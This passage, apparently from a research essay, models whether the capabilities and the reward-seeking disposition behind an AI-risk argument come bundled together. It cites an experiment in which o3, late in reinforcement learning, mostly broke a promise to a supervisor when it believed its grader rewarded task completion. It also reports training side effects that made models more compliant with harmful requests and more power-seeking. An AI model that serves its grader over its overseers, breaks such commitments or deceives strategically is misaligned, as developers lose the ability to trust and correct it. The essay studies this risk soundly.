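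Applying the loadings to the system in the argument also requires extrapolation, because they come from existing models and that system is usually stronger than all of them. A linear relationship among today's models may not hold beyond their range. The meaning of *g* = 2 also depends on the comparison group, since it refers to a far stronger system if the group includes only frontier models than if it also includes small models from 2023.

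### Training as a shared cause

Training produces both a system's skills and its dispositions, so it can link premises that seem unrelated. Some direct evidence now supports this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at several points during reinforcement learning to find out whether it did what it believed its grader rewarded. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that serves the developer and one that serves the grader act the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

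They therefore trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped the two. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
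|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version depended far more on its belief about the grader. On 14 coding evaluations of programming style preferences, the model also trended towards siding with the grader more often, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

This training was meant to improve the model's capabilities, but it also seems to have strengthened a disposition close to the one in the fourth premise. Højmark and colleagues expect models with more situational awareness to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. If so, the first two premises help cause the fourth, and a forecaster who treats the fourth as independent of them will underestimate the chance that all the premises hold together.

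*Physics of RL*, a forum post that uses a mathematical toy model, suggests a reason. Unlike a trick for a single task, working out what the grader wants transfers from one training task to another. In the toy model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Developers also use varied training to make models broadly capable, so it could raise both *g* and this disposition.

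The o3 results warrant caution because they come from a single training run without any safety training, and the trend varied between evaluations. A model may also side with its grader without hiding anything. Still, the experiment comes closer than most to the conditions that Shi and colleagues set for strategic deception, because it changes what the model believes will be rewarded and tests whether the model's choice changes.

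If safety training comes later and differs between companies, a comparison of released models might not show the link between capability and the disposition. One developer might remove most of the disposition and another very little, so the correlation with capability across their models could be close to zero. That would be reassuring about the released models, but not about an unreleased model whose safety training had failed.

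Dispositions also affect one another. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen each of 24 traits separately in three models and measured how the others changed. They used up to four methods per model, from simple instructions to reinforcement learning. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted trait.

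Some side effects were unwelcome. After training on examples of cooperative behaviour, all three models complied more with harmful requests. Training on examples of virtue ethics made them more spiteful. Models trained to claim that they were sentient often became more power-seeking.

Hunter and colleagues found three clusters of traits, which accounted for about half of the variance. That looks less one-dimensional than the capability data, although a study of changes within models isn't strictly comparable with a study of differences between models. The result gives little support to a single "badness" factor.

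The side effects also differ from ordinary correlations, which are the same in both directions. When the researchers trained models on examples, the effect of trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of B on A, with a correlation of only 0.18 between the two. With reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56. The threshold model does not allow for such one-way effects.

The links were also hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the actual side effects of training on examples, and forecasts based on human personality research did about as well. Results from the same training on other models were much better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71. So a forecaster's sense that two dispositions are unrelated is weak evidence that they are, and experiments on similar models are much more useful. However, Hunter and colleagues did not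 measure capabilities, and they ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

### The case for bundling and the case for separateness

The argument that the premises hold together can start from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models. That corresponds to a typical loading of √0.75, or 0.87. If the three capability premises have this loading and thresholds of 0, a system with *g* = 2 satisfies all three with a probability of 99.9%. With loadings of 0.71, the probability is still 93%. The need for all three capabilities would then offer almost no protection against a very capable system, and the o3 results suggest that the training that produces such a system may also strengthen the disposition.

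The weak point is that those loadings come from benchmarks that mostly don't test the premises.

*CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks like those that psychologists give to people, gives some support to the view that AI skills are separate. The first component explained only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept two components. A first component of that size means that the average correlation between tasks is no more than 0.39, regardless of the number of tasks. If each premise has a 50% chance of holding and the premises correlate at 0.39, the probability that all of them hold is 0.22 for three premises and 0.17 for four. Unreliable tests can't explain every low correlation. The study reports a working-memory correlation of 0.08 for models, compared with 0.32 for people, even though the models' scores were highly reliable.

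These figures weaken the case for bundling only somewhat. The second component's eigenvalue was 2.22, modestly above the 1.82 threshold for chance. The first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, so larger models were still better overall. And 0.17 is nearly three times the 0.0625 that comes from multiplying four even chances, so even this evidence doesn't justify treating the premises as independent.

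A sceptic can make the better argument for separateness by showing that just one necessary skill has a low loading and a high threshold, even if skills in general are related. Recognising a realistic test is a plausible candidate, but nobody has measured its loading across a large and varied set of frontier models.

The disposition's loading could be positive or negative. The formula for three premises can handle this if the premises are situational awareness, planning and the disposition. When each premise has even odds and the correlations are unequal, the chance that all three hold is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of the three correlations. If the two capabilities correlate at 0.73 and the disposition is unrelated to both, that chance is 0.19. It is 0.31 if the disposition rises with capability as steeply as sycophancy did in 2024, and 0.14 if it falls with capability as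 compliance with jailbreaks did in the later tests.

Existing tests are unlikely to settle the sign. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that 58% test misleading output that need not serve any goal, and that tests of strategic deception are still few and limited. They also found few tests of whether models describe their own capabilities accurately.

For a very capable system, the chance that all four premises hold depends more on the disposition than on the remaining uncertainty about the capabilities. The next table shows this chance at *g* = 2 for different probabilities that the system has the disposition.

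| Loadings of the three capabilities | Disposition 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Two at 0.71, one at 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Replacing a strong loading with a very weak one lowers the chance that all the premises hold by about a third, while lowering the probability of the disposition from 90% to 10% divides that chance by nine.
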